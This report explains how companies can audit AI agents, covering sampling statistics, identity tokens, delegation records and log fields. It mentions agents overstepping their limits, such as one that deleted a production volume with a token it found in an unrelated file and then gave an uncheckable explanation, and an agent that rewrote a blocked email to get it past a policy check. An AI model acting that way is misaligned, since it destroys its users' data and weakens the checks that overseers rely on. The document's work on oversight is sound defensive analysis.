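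A full review of a high-ranked action involves reading the instruction and the execution trace to check that the agent acted on the right thing. The review should happen while recovery is still possible. If the database provider keeps deleted databases for 48 hours, a daily review can catch a wrongful deletion in time to restore the database, but a weekly review will usually be too late. Even a prompt audit can only limit the consequences of a sent email, so the most sensitive messages need approval before the agent sends them.

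### What a random sample can show

The ranking may be wrong about which actions are dangerous. To check it, the auditor reviews a random sample of the remaining runs.

Suppose a share p of all runs is harmful, and the auditor draws n runs at random. The probability that none of them is harmful is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1% and n is 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. An auditor who finds no harmful runs in a sample of 300 can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 1%.

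The sample size n needed for another rate p is the solution to (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which is n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). For small p this is close to 3/p, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three. For a rate of 1 in 5,000, the exact formula gives 14,977 runs.

| Clean runs reviewed | Harm rate is below (95% confidence) | Reviewing time at ten minutes a run |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 50 hours |
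| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 500 hours |
| 15,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 2,500 hours |

A random sample of 300 tasks can easily miss rare harm. In the earlier example, 4 of 20,000 daily tasks were harmful, or 1 in 5,000. A random sample of 300 would contain no harmful task about 94% of the time. A clean sample would also be compatible with a harm rate just under 1%, or almost 200 harmful tasks a day. Random sampling puts an upper bound on the harm rate, but it is a poor way to find individual rare mistakes. If the auditor finds one harmful task among the 300, the upper bound rises to about 1.6%, and the next step is to search all the records for similar cases.

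The calculation assumes that the sampled runs are independent. Drawing them at random from the whole period achieves this, but taking the last 300 runs on a Friday doesn't, since they may all belong to one migration. A sample of thirty batches of ten nearly identical runs contains only about thirty independent observations, which raises the ceiling to close to 10%.

Reviewers also have to recognise harm. Someone who doesn't know the retailer's systems could easily miss a deletion of the wrong database. If reviewers recognise a share d of harmful runs and find no harm in n runs, the ceiling on the rate of harmful runs is about 3/(nd). If they miss half of the harmful runs, finding no harm in 300 runs gives a ceiling of about 2% instead of 1%. The company can estimate d by mixing copies of runs with known mistakes into the sample and measuring the share that reviewers find.

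### Near misses and blocked attempts

An audit should count blocked attempts at harmful actions as well as actual damage. When a database service refuses a deletion because the agent's token doesn't cover it, the company loses nothing, but with a broader token the same mistake would have destroyed the database. Suppose an agent causes no harm in 300 sampled runs, but in six of them it tries to delete a live database and only a permission block stops it. The company should know about that 2% rate before it gives the agent wider permissions.

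In October 2026, three US agencies published voluntary practices for rogue agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the practices define a near miss as an event that did not become an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies also want organisations to share information about near misses with them. The agencies wrote the practices mainly for organisations that train and test highly capable agents, but companies that deploy agents can use them too.

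The agencies count an agent's action as an incident only if neither the operator nor an attacker instructed the agent to take it, which excludes prompt injection. An auditor often can't tell whether anyone gave such an instruction until someone has investigated, so it is simpler to collect every blocked or narrowly avoided harm and sort the cases by cause later.

Near misses may be more common than harm. Gulf News' *Rapid rogue AI containment remains a challenge* reports a Dataiku survey in which 48% of chief information officers said they had caught an agent that violated the business's intentions before it had any real impact, and 31% said there had been an impact. So about six in ten of those who had encountered such an agent had caught it in time. The survey counted executives rather than incidents, and small near misses are easy to forget or never notice, so the true proportion of incidents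 that are near misses could be much higher.

Counts of blocked attempts are less useful for comparing agents, because an agent with narrow permissions will be refused more often than an equally careless one with unrestricted access. If the company counts refusals against an agent's owner, the owner can improve their record by giving the agent more access.

### Auditing again after a change

A sample of runs describes the agent that produced them. An auditor who applies the result to next month's runs assumes that the agent and its tasks will stay much the same. A model update breaks this assumption, because the new model may make different mistakes and none of its runs have been reviewed. Reviewers who easily recognised the old model's mistakes may overlook the new ones.

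The count of clean runs should therefore restart from zero after an update. This limits how low a rate of harm a company can demonstrate for an agent that runs infrequently. At fifty runs a day, an agent needs six days to produce 300 runs and 300 days to produce 15,000. If the supplier replaces the model every two months, the company will have about 3,000 runs from each version. Even if it reviews them all and finds no harm, it can't show that the rate of harm is below about 1 in 1,000. The company would do better to limit the damage the agent can do than to wait for statistical evidence that it is safe.

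Changes to instructions and tools can matter just as much. A new line telling the agent to finish without asking questions may make a cautious agent reckless, and a new deletion tool adds unranked actions to the list. A small change, such as correcting a spelling mistake, hardly justifies reviewing another 300 runs. The comparison on fixed tasks described earlier and a full review of the first fifty live runs may be enough. The company also needs to know when a change has happened, so it should ask suppliers for notice of updates or, where they allow it, keep using a fixed model version until it has tested the next one.

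### What Australia and NIST ask for

On 4 June 2026, Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (DTA), which advises the government on technology, released detailed guidance on overseeing agents, the *Agentic AI addendum to the AI technical standard for Australian Government*. The DTA presents the addendum as best practice and expects government bodies that explore or use agents to apply it.

Under the addendum, government bodies must give each agent a unique identity with its own access privileges, and make a human accountable for what it does. They must also test agents, including by periodic re-validation, and monitor them continuously. Suggested monitoring includes checking that an agent stays within its permitted scope, examining errors from failed tool calls and watching for changes in its authorisations.

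Other provisions recommend that government bodies list the tools each agent needs, block access to the rest and maintain approvals for high-impact tools. They also recommend a "control tower", a central system that shows which agents and versions are running. Together, these measures would provide most of what an auditor needs for the inventory and the comparison of permissions. But the addendum gives no method for ranking actions and no sample sizes, and its word "periodic" leaves each body to decide whether a model update requires a new review.

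A separate Australian policy requires government bodies to keep a register of AI uses with an accountable owner for each. DTA (2026) set the first of the policy's new requirements to begin on 15 June 2026 and the rest in December. One use, such as processing applications, may involve a dozen agents, so the register is not an agent inventory.

The addendum's rules for retiring an agent could also hinder later audits. Under these rules, government bodies are to remove or repurpose the tools and logs unique to that agent. If the agent's mistakes are discovered a year later, the evidence may be gone, so someone should copy the records an audit would need beforehand.

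In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) plans guidance more closely tied to existing security rules. Its SP 800-53 is a large catalogue of security and privacy controls, and an overlay adapts a selection of them to a particular technology. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* explains that an overlay can modify controls, add guidance and fill in values that the catalogue leaves open. In August 2025, NIST proposed five overlays for AI, including one for single agents and one for several agents working together. Organisations will not have to use them.

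Neither agent overlay is available yet. NIST had hoped to publish a first draft for one of the five overlays early in the US fiscal year that began in October 2025. Its project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, as updated on 20 October 2026, still lists both agent overlays as proposed. The only outline on the page is for predictive AI, which forecasts outcomes and doesn't act. The update mainly changed the name, because a September executive order told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". A company that wants to audit its agents now will have to adapt the general catalogue itself.

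### What the reviewing costs

A company that reviewed everything its agents did would often spend more time on reviews than the agents saved. Suppose agents complete 20,000 tasks a day and each task saves an employee five minutes, for a total of 1,667 hours. If each review takes ten minutes, checking every task takes 3,333 hours, twice the time saved.

Suppose the ranking selects 600 tasks a day for full review, made up of the 400 with an irreversible action and 200 others that reach many people or involve sensitive data. Reviewing them takes 100 hours a day, or 6% of the time saved. A random sample of 300 tasks a month adds 50 hours a month. A sample of 15,000 would take as many hours as the company saves in a day and a half. A company this size could do that occasionally, though it would take one reviewer more than a year.

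Whether the reviews are worth the money depends on the losses they avoid. If a ten-minute review costs $10, checking all 20,000 tasks costs $200,000 a day and checking the 600 costs $6,000. Suppose the 600 include all four of the day's harmful tasks, and reviewers catch 80% of them, or 3.2 a day on average. Reviewing every task then pays for itself only if catching a mistake saves more than $62,500 on average, while reviewing the 600 pays for itself above $1,875. This comparison favours the ranking by assuming it misses no harmful tasks, and the random sample tests that assumption.

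The 100 hours a day would also require about a dozen full-time reviewers, who may tire as the testers in Anthropic's study apparently did. Programs can do part of the work, such as checking that every payment matches an invoice, so that people spend their time on cases that need judgement.

For some agents, nearly every action ranks high. A payments agent that saves five minutes per payment loses the company time if each payment needs a ten-minute review. Instead of reviewing every payment, the company can often make payments less dangerous by limiting them to known suppliers and small amounts, or by holding them for a day so that staff can cancel them, much as Railway now delays deletions. If no such change is possible and a mistake would be serious, the time needed for review is a good reason to leave the task with a person.

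## Tracing an action to the agent and the person who delegated it

A reviewer who finds a wrongful deletion needs to know which agent made it and on whose behalf. The log often can't show this, because the agent used an employee's credentials and the service recorded the action as the employee's. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the standards body OpenID Foundation, South (2025) warns that services often can't distinguish an agent's actions from its user's.

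### One deletion, logged two ways

Suppose the retailer's clean-up agent deletes the live supplier database using the administrator's own credentials. The database service writes a line like this:

```
2026-10-08 15:12:40  user=db-admin-07  action=delete  database=suppliers
```

An investigator would reasonably conclude that the administrator deleted the database himself. If the agent has its own identity and the service records it, the line becomes:

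```
2026-10-08 15:12:40  principal=db-admin-07  agent=cleanup-agent  action=delete  database=suppliers
```

When the record of a deletion names both the agent and the administrator who delegated the task, an investigator knows to look for the agent's execution trace and the administrator's instruction, and can search for everything else the agent deleted that day. An administrator who deleted the database by hand would also find it harder to blame the agent, because the record of his own deletion would not normally name one.

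The log needs to identify both the agent that acted and the person who delegated the action. If twenty employees use the same clean-up agent and the service records only the agent, an investigator can't tell from the log which employee delegated the action.

### Putting both names in a token

OAuth is a widely used standard for letting one program use a service on a person's behalf. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, add a way for a program to trade one token for another, which can put two names in the new token. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, published their specification. At the retailer, it could work like this:

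1. The administrator logs in to the company's authorisation server, the system that issues tokens, and receives a token that identifies him.
2. The agent proves its own identity to the server with a cryptographic key and receives a token of its own.
3. The agent sends both tokens to the server and asks for a new one to use at the database service. The specification calls the administrator's token the subject token and the agent's token the actor token.
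4. The server checks both tokens and whether this agent may act for this administrator. It then issues a token containing both names, the permitted operations and an expiry time.
5. The agent attaches the new token to its deletion request. The database service checks that the token is genuine, current and valid for deletions, then deletes the database and writes both names in its log.

Each labelled item in a token is called a claim. The new token has the administrator's name in its subject claim and the agent's name in its "act" (actor) claim. For the check in step 4, the administrator's token may include a "may_act" claim, which identifies who is allowed to act for him.

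The actor token is optional. If the agent sends only the administrator's token, the server can only issue a token that makes the administrator appear to be the one acting. Jones and colleagues call this impersonation. Within the rights the token covers, the service can't distinguish the agent from the administrator. With delegation, the agent keeps its own identity and is identified to the service as the administrator's representative. The agent can delete the same databases either way, so a developer who chooses impersonation for convenience may not notice the difference until someone has to read the log.

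The log may also omit the delegation. An agent can request a token that names both itself and the administrator, but whether it receives one depends on the authorisation server's policy. The specification covers how programs request tokens and leaves logging to each service, so a service could check both names and still record only the administrator's.

Many of these tokens are bearer tokens, which a service accepts from whoever presents them. The agent's name in the log therefore shows which agent the token was issued to, but another program may have used it. PocketOS's agent used a token it found in an unrelated file. If that token had named a different agent, a log based on it would have identified the wrong agent. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines to help organisations avoid exposing tokens to attackers, and the same precautions would make tokens harder for agents to find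 by accident. A company can also use tokens that work only with a key held by the agent they were issued to.

Token exchange doesn't help when an agent works in an employee's browser session. South points out that agents controlling a visual interface bypass the authorisation controls built for APIs, so the service will log only the employee unless it can recognise the agent some other way.

Agents that work for a team cause a different problem, because the token has only one subject. If three people give an agent instructions in a shared chat channel, someone has to decide whose name goes in the token. According to South, no popular protocol supports shared agents. The company could name the person whose message prompted the action as the subject and keep a reference to the conversation.

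### When one agent calls another

Suppose the clean-up agent chooses which databases to delete but leaves the deleting to a second agent. The deletion agent exchanges the token it receives for a new one, and the server can nest the clean-up agent's name inside the new "act" claim:

```
{
  "sub": "db-admin-07",
  "act": {
    "sub": "deletion-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "cleanup-agent" }
  }
}
```

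The administrator is still the subject. The deletion agent is the current actor, and the clean-up agent, which acted before it, is one level deeper. A longer chain has more levels, and the earliest agent is always the deepest.

Jones and colleagues require the service to base its access decision on the top-level claims and the current actor, with earlier agents listed for information only. Even if the retailer has barred the clean-up agent from deleting anything, the database service will accept the deletion agent's request unless the authorisation server refused the exchange. This is the confused deputy problem described earlier, though an auditor can at least use the nested names to find it afterwards.

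The chain in the log may also be wrong or incomplete. According to a draft submitted to the IETF, token exchange doesn't define how to preserve and validate the chain over successive exchanges. A server could omit the clean-up agent, and the database service would have no standard way to detect the omission. An agent that exchanges its own token twice, perhaps to narrow its permissions, can also appear twice, so a chain with three names may involve only two agents.

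Withdrawing a delegation is also harder once agents have exchanged tokens. Jones and colleagues treat each exchange as a one-time event that doesn't closely tie the new token to the old one. If the administrator cancels his token after seeing something go wrong, the deletion agent's token may keep working until it expires. At five requests a second, the agent could make up to 18,000 more requests if its token has an hour left, or 300 if it has a minute left.

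Short expiry times limit the damage, but a faster agent can still do more before its token expires. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) describes a proposal to limit the number of operations instead of the time. If the agent has to renew its authority after every n operations, it can perform at most n unauthorised ones, however fast it works.

### Two tasks in one log

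Even a log with the right names may not show which task an action belonged to. Mishra and Sharad (2026) prove in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* that audit logs and causal traces are not, in general, enough to determine this. A causal trace, which contains less than an execution trace, shows which requests triggered which others, using an identifier that the first program attaches to its request and each later program passes on. Mishra and Sharad define a delegation as a lasting grant of authority from a principal to an agent, which may cover many separate requests.

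Suppose the administrator gives the clean-up agent two jobs on the same afternoon. One is to clear out the old test databases, and the other is to merge the records from two supplier databases into a new one. The agent works on both at once, using the same identity.

| Time | Logged action | Causal trace | One possible history | Another possible history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15:08 | List all databases | T1 | Clean-up | Clean-up |
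| 15:09 | Read suppliers-old | T2 | Merge | Merge |
| 15:10 | Delete test-checkout | T3 | Clean-up | Clean-up |
| 15:11 | Write to suppliers-new | T4 | Merge | Merge |
| 15:12 | Delete suppliers-old | T5 | Merge | Clean-up |

If the last deletion belonged to the merge, the agent may have been removing a database it had finished copying. If it belonged to the clean-up, the agent took the word "old" to mean an old test database and deleted live data that the merge still needed. The first three columns are the same in both cases, but the retailer would have to fix a different instruction in each.

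Each call in this example started its own trace, so the traces don't connect any of the actions. Longer traces wouldn't necessarily help, because an agent might combine both jobs in one trace by handling them in a batch, or split one job across two traces by retrying it an hour later.

The proof is short. Let E be the set of logged events, C the causal links between them, and A their attributes, such as the time, the actor and the database. Let R be the true assignment of events to delegations. An ordinary logging system works like a function that discards R:

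F(E, C, A, R) = (E, C, A)

If a different assignment R′ moves one deletion from the merge to the clean-up, F(E, C, A, R′) is still (E, C, A). Because R and R′ produce the same log, nobody can tell from the log which is correct. With n events and two delegations that each account for at least one event, there are 2ⁿ − 2 possible assignments, or 30 for the five events in the table.

The proof assumes at least two events, at least two delegations, and a log whose attributes and causal links don't encode which delegation an event belongs to. It also treats every assignment of events to delegations as possible, which is unrealistic. For example, if the merge job's permissions didn't include deletion, both deletions must belong to the clean-up. An investigator would also guess correctly that deleting test-checkout had nothing to do with suppliers. So these records can't guarantee the right answer,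 but an informed guess may still often be correct.

The argument depends mostly on its assumption about what the log contains. If the retailer issued a separate token for each job and logged its identifier, the record would include the missing information and the proof would no longer apply. An execution trace that linked each call to a single instruction would have the same effect.

The paper introduces the proof with a short example that is faulty. It groups six events by trace and then by tool, but each trace contains all the events from one tool and no others, so the two groupings are identical. The full proof doesn't depend on this example, and a later one with five events does show the ambiguity.

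### Recording the task as it happens

Mishra and Sharad propose a gateway, a program between the agents and their tools that records which delegation each call belongs to. The gateway gives every delegation an identifier, ties it to a principal who has logged in, and attaches it to each event in the log. When an agent starts another agent under a new delegation, the gateway records the original delegation's identifier as well. An investigator can then retrieve everything that followed from one grant of authority, including the work of other agents. The gateway marks any call that arrives without an identifier.

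In the merge example, the last line of the log would include an identifier for either the clean-up or the merge, which would remove the ambiguity. A session number is less reliable, because a retry may start a new session and a second agent usually has its own. Agents should not write the identifiers themselves, because a faulty or compromised agent could attribute its actions to another delegation.

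The researchers tested other methods on simulated logs, with 3,000 runs for each of three kinds of work. Grouping events by causal trace recovered a median of 6% of a delegation's events when agents read from several tools in parallel, and 4% when they often retried failed steps. In these two settings, a typical delegation was split into 35 and 55 unconnected pieces, respectively. When several agents worked together, the median was 100%, but only because the simulation happened to give each delegation one connected trace.

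The results for more sophisticated methods are harder to use. The paper's text and results table are inconsistent about which method produced two of the figures. The recovery rate also doesn't penalise a method for including events from other delegations, so a method that put a whole day's events into one group would score 100%.

The gateway recovers every event that passes through it, but the test's design guaranteed this result. The researchers took the correct answers from the gateway's own records, so the test couldn't have exposed a mistake in those records. The simulation also sent only about 80% of tool calls through the gateway. In real use, coverage depends on whether agents can reach a service without going through the gateway. PocketOS's agent sent its request straight to Railway, so a gateway would have recorded the deletion only if the company had forced all of the agent's traffic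 through it.

Mishra and Sharad measured the cost in a smaller test with real tool calls and about 70,000 events:

| | Ordinary record | With delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Size of each event | 341 bytes | 588 bytes |
| Added delay, median | None | 0.01 milliseconds |
| Added delay, 95th percentile | None | 0.29 milliseconds |

Each record grows by 247 bytes, or 72%. A company whose agents complete 20,000 tasks a day, at 100 calls each, would store about half a gigabyte more each day, which is cheap. The researchers expect higher costs at full scale. They didn't measure the work of connecting a gateway to every tool, which is probably the main expense.

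They also estimate that the gateway reduces a typical investigative search from 6–14 operations to 1–3, but they didn't time any analysts. Both researchers work at Splunk, which sells log-analysis software.

### Authority and intention

A complete delegation record would show the retailer that the agent deleted the database under the authority the administrator gave it for the clean-up, but not whether he wanted that database deleted. Mishra and Sharad state this limit explicitly. The gateway would attribute the deletion to the same delegation even if an outsider's planted instruction had caused it.

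In one example, a user asks an agent to summarise sales for the fourth quarter. The agent reads the sales spreadsheet, searches the customer database, opens a table of employees' pay and posts a detailed breakdown to a widely read chat channel. All four actions have the same delegation identifier, which makes the move from sales to pay easy to spot but doesn't show why it happened. The user may have wanted staff costs in the summary, the agent may have misread the request, or a document may have contained a prompt injection.

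South contrasts agents with older software, where clicking a particular button was clear evidence of what the user wanted. An agent has to infer what the user wants from ordinary language, and sometimes from a forwarded email or a scanned invoice.

A recorded approval is better evidence, especially if the request named the database. But South expects users to face thousands of authorisation requests and warns that they may approve them reflexively. A reflexive approval shows only that someone pressed a button, perhaps without reading the database's name. Deciding who was at fault requires reviewing the whole incident.

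### Chains that cross companies

Suppose a buyer at the retailer tells a purchasing agent to redirect a delivery. The agent contacts the supplier's agent, which instructs a courier, and the goods go to the wrong address. The courier logged the supplier's agent as the source of the instruction, and the supplier logged the retailer's agent. Only the retailer knows about the buyer, so finding the original instruction requires records from all three companies.

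According to South, current OAuth methods work well within a single trust domain, such as one company's internal systems, but may be inadequate across several. The retailer's authorisation server can verify the retailer's own buyer and agent, but the courier may have no relationship with that server and no reason to trust the names it issues.

Several drafts propose extensions, but a company can't assume that its suppliers will adopt any of them. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) explains that the "act" claim is a useful building block, but that existing specifications don't define a consistent way to represent delegated actors across different kinds of token. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) combines existing extensions to cover identity across domains, evidence of the user's consent, and delegation through several agents.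 The IETF draft *OAuth 2.0 Extension* would have let an application name the specific agent when asking for a user's consent, but it has expired.

Privacy also complicates long chains, because the retailer may not want to give the courier the buyer's name. The IETF draft on delegation paths offers versions that disclose the full chain, part of it, or only the current actor. The retailer could also send a reference number that it can later match to the buyer. That would be enough for an investigation if the companies agreed beforehand to keep their records and answer each other's questions.

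Even when the companies can identify everyone involved, they have to decide whose authority applies. Tallam asks whether an agent that receives a task from another agent should use the first agent's authority, its own, or neither. The supplier's agent can redirect any of the supplier's deliveries, but the buyer may redirect only the retailer's. If the supplier's agent uses its full authority, one wrong digit in an order number could redirect another customer's delivery. A safer rule would permit only actions that both the buyer and the supplier's agent are allowed to take.

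That rule wouldn't solve another of Tallam's problems, in which an agent combines information from several permitted sources. A manager might be allowed to see a staff list and total wages by department, but not anyone's individual pay. If a department has one employee, an agent that combines the two sources reveals that person's pay. Tallam emphasises that such failures don't need an attacker. The log would show two authorised reads, so the auditor would have to examine the agent's answer to notice the disclosure.

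### NIST's open questions

In February 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, by Booth, Fisher and two colleagues at NIST, asked for comments on a possible project to apply existing identity standards to agents. NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) would run the project, which would aim to link agents to specific users and each agent's actions to that agent's own identity.

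One question in the paper is whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for a task. A fixed identity lets an auditor collect an agent's mistakes over months, while a temporary one separates jobs like the clean-up and the merge. A company can get both benefits by giving the agent a permanent name and each delegation its own identifier. Another question is what information an identity should include. The model and software versions from the company's inventory would be a good start.

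Booth and colleagues raise other, harder questions, including how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do, and how an agent might convey the intent of its actions. An agent could record its reason for each deletion, but that reason would be wrong if the agent was mistaken. They also ask how to make agents' logs tamper-proof and how to bind agents' actions to a human's authorisation so that nobody can later deny it. Such a binding would settle who authorised the clean-up, but not whether it was supposed to include the supplier database.

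The paper drew more than 600 responses, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. NIST had separately requested comments on securing agents. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) reports a consensus in those filings that NIST's existing digital identity guidelines are the right foundation but incomplete for agents. Some companies that called for verifiable agent identities, such as Okta, sell identity products.

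NIST followed up with two blog posts. In August, Fisher (2026) argued in *Back to the Future* for giving agents a strong identity foundation. Booth (2026) published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* on 27 October. According to Biometric Update's summary of the ten tenets, each agent should be treated as an accountable identity, separate from the people it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. The summary adds that an agent's access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and that the agent should not be able to alter the record of its actions.

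These tenets answer some of the February questions in principle, but NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't yet fully meet all the tenets. It plans demonstrations for businesses and consumers, followed by a practice guide. NCCoE still invites comments on a rolling basis through its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The February paper left external agents from untrusted sources out of the first phase, so companies that receive requests from such agents may have to wait longer for advice.

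## What an agent's audit log must record

The retailer may know which agent deleted the supplier database, for which task and on whose authority, and still not know why the agent chose that database. It won't find the reason in an ordinary security log, because IT departments keep such logs mainly to establish who did what, which is often easy to establish when a failure isn't malicious.

### What a conventional log holds

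Control AU-3 in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53, 2020) is a common American standard for log contents. As reproduced in Tarleton State University's *AU-3*, the control requires every audit record to establish what type of event occurred, when and where it occurred, its source, its outcome, and who or what was involved. Open Security Architecture's *AU-03 Content of Audit Records* gives examples such as time stamps, network addresses, user or process identifiers and filenames.

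An entry for the supplier database that meets this standard might look like this:

```
2026-10-08 15:12:40  host=db-test-02  source=10.0.4.17
principal=db-admin-07  agent=cleanup-agent
action=delete  database=suppliers  outcome=success
```

Such an entry can do much to establish misuse. If a warehouse clerk copies the payroll files, the log records his name, the files and the time, and the company can check the entry against its rule that warehouse staff may not open payroll files. Investigators can then interview the clerk and his colleagues about his reasons.

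The log entry for the clean-up agent shows a permitted agent taking a permitted action, so an investigator would find no broken rule. Questioning the agent is also less useful than questioning the clerk. When PocketOS's founder asked his agent why it had deleted the volume, it gave a plausible explanation that nobody could check.

An enhancement to AU-3, reproduced in CSF Tools' *AU-3(1): Additional Audit Information*, has organisations add log fields of their own choosing for systems at NIST's moderate and high security levels. The suggested additions include the access rules the system applied and the individual users behind a group account. A company can therefore add fields for agents while still following the catalogue, but it has to work out for itself which ones it needs.

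### Fields that explain a mistake

The most important addition to the log is the exact text of the instruction, along with the earlier messages in the conversation. In the gym case, an auditor could use the exact words to see whether the agent misread a question as an order. The delegation identifier described earlier connects those words to a person and a task.

The log must also record the agent's standing instructions, the versions of its model and surrounding software, and settings such as whether the approval step was on. Without these, an investigator can't tell whether the agent ignored a rule or never received it. The standing instructions may change every week, so the log should identify the version in force when the agent acted.

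The log should also record the material the agent read, such as documents, search results and notes saved from earlier sessions. If the agent deleted the wrong database because a planning document named the wrong one, the mistake began with whoever wrote the document. If the agent followed a command hidden in a web page, the case is a prompt injection. The log should hold a copy or a fixed revision of each item, because someone may correct the document as soon as they discover the deletion.

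A record of a tool call is only useful if it includes the call's parameters and results. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a log that records a call to a database but omits the query and the data returned. An investigator would know that the agent consulted the database, but not what it searched for or found. Results can also show that a tool was at fault, for instance if a tool for listing databases labelled a live database as a test one.

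The log should record approvals and refusals because they show how the agent arrived at an action. In another example from Nian and colleagues, an agent tries to send an email and a policy check blocks it. The agent changes the text and tries again, and a person approves the second version. A log containing only the sent email would omit the refusal, so an auditor wouldn't know to ask whether the agent had fixed the problem or found a way around the check. The log should also include what the approver saw, since approving "delete 11 databases" is different from approving a list of the 11 databases' names.

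The log should record the state before each change, to show what the agent was about to affect. For a price list, this can be the old price, which also makes the error easy to correct. Copying a whole database before each deletion would take a lot of storage, but the log can record the database's size, when it was last used, and its label in the company's inventory. These details should come from the database service and the inventory, not the agent.

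The last field records whether anyone can undo the action, how, and until when. It does little to explain the mistake but matters most in the first hours after it, as PocketOS found. Public descriptions of agents seldom cover this. Shi and DiFranzo found a clear account of recovery in only 2 of their 63 sources, while far more clearly showed monitoring. They didn't count retries as recovery, because repeating a wrong refund makes matters worse. One person did most of the classifying, but the gap between recovery and monitoring is too large for a few borderline cases to explain.

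### One record of a mistaken deletion

Suppose the retailer has a live database called "suppliers" and an old test copy called "supplier". Someone has stored both in the test project, where the clean-up agent may delete things. A fuller record of the deletion might look like this:

```
ENTRY            412, run 2026-10-08-31
TIME             2026-10-08 15:12:40
AGENT            cleanup-agent
DELEGATION       D-118, from db-admin-07, expires 18:00
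INSTRUCTION      "Clear out the old test databases before
                 Friday's migration."
STANDING RULES   version 14
MODEL/SOFTWARE   model version 6.2, harness version 3.8
MATERIAL READ    migration notes, revision 6: "supplier" is a
                   test copy and can go
                 database list, 15:08: 40 names, including
                   "supplier" and "suppliers"
TOOL CALL        delete_database(project="test",
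                   name="suppliers")
PERMISSION       allowed, token covers deletion in "test"
APPROVAL         not requested, rules require none in "test"
STATE BEFORE     212 GB, last written 15:12:31,
                   inventory label: LIVE
RESULT           deleted 15:12:41
UNDO             provider can restore until
                   2026-10-10 15:12:41
PREVIOUS HASH    7be0c4...
```

The migration notes named the test copy, but the agent passed the deletion tool a name with one extra letter. The agent seems to have had the right goal and made an error in carrying it out. If revision 6 of the notes had named "suppliers", the agent would have followed a person's mistake. If the notes had named no databases and the agent had deleted everything older than ninety days, the retailer would suspect that the agent had misread an instruction.

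Investigators can also use the record to identify repairs. A program had written to the database nine seconds before the agent deleted it, so a rule against deleting databases in active use would have stopped the agent. The inventory had the right label for the database, but no check compared that label with the tool call. The approval rule treated everything in the test project as a test resource.

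Even this record doesn't explain why the model produced the extra letter. Some developer guidance therefore recommends logging the agent's reasoning, including how it divided up the goal, which plans it rejected and how the material it retrieved influenced its decisions. Yu (2026), in *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited*, likewise wants an audit trail to record why an agent acted and link each action to the request that triggered it. But his short code example stores little beyond the time, the session, the function name and the stage of the call. Reasoning text can provide useful leads, though it may not reflect what produced the action.

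### Five properties of an auditable agent

A log with all these fields can still have gaps, because some actions may never be recorded and someone may alter the log later. Nian and colleagues propose a way to measure such gaps. They start from five things an auditor should be able to determine: what the action was, its context, whether it complied with a stated rule, who or what was responsible, and how well the evidence is protected. Each depends on one property of the system.

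| Property | What the auditor can establish | Main measure |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What the agent did | Share of relevant actions in the log, and share of the necessary details kept for each |
| Lifecycle coverage | What happened around the action, such as retries and approvals | Share of phases the log covers, and how much is missing |
| Policy checkability | Whether the action broke a rule | Share of rules for which the log can settle compliance |
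| Responsibility attribution | Which agents and people stand behind the action | Share of actions with a complete chain |
| Evidence integrity | Whether anyone could have altered the log unnoticed | Four-level scale |

Action recoverability needs two measures, coverage and fidelity, because a log can contain every action and almost no detail. Suppose the clean-up run included 50 relevant actions and the log recorded 45 of them. Coverage is 45/50, or 90%. If an investigator needs six details about each action and the log keeps three, fidelity is 3/6, or 50%.

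Lifecycle coverage also doesn't account for how long a missing phase lasted. If the log covers nine of a run's ten phases, coverage is 90% whether the missing phase lasted one step or a thousand. A second measure therefore adds up the length of everything missing from the log.

Policy checkability depends on which fields the log records. For example, the retailer might let an agent delete a live database only with a person's approval. A program checking the log against this rule can conclude that the agent complied, that it broke the rule, or that the result is undecidable because the log lacks the necessary information. Nian and colleagues prove that if a rule requires a field that no relevant entry contains, the result is always undecidable, however many events the company logs. If the retailer's log omits the inventory's live or test label, the program can't tell whether an unapproved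 deletion broke the rule.

The proof follows almost directly from the definition, which is stricter than it needs to be. If the log shows that a person approved the deletion, the agent complied whether or not the database was live, so the missing label doesn't matter. Even so, a company should write its rules first and then check that the log has the fields to test them.

Nian and colleagues count a system as auditable if it reaches a minimum score on each of five properties. They leave the minimums to each organisation and offer no evidence on where to set them. They also restrict the framework to rules that a program can check, which excludes "Delete only the databases the administrator meant". Even if a log got the top score on all five properties, a person would still have to judge what the administrator meant by "old".

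### How the researchers tested it

Nian and colleagues support their proposal with three sets of results, all from tools they built. The first scanned the code of six open-source agent projects, including OpenHands, and reported 617 security problems, rating 269 of them critical. In 64% of cases, an agent's tool accepted input from the language model without checking it. The researchers argue that systems with such basic weaknesses are unlikely to produce trustworthy records.

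That is plausible, but the count doesn't show how many actions the projects' logs omit. Some of the 617 may be false alarms, since the tool placed only 134 in its highest confidence tier. When the researchers scanned OpenClaw with a later version of the tool, they got 680 raw findings, and automatic sorting dismissed 615 as likely false positives.

The second tool, Aegis, intercepts each tool call before it runs and allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. It then writes a signed record of the call, its parameters, its result and the decision. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a hand-picked set and wrongly stopped 6 of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). It added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. At the median, 100 calls would take less than a second longer in total, while the language model may need several seconds for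 each call.

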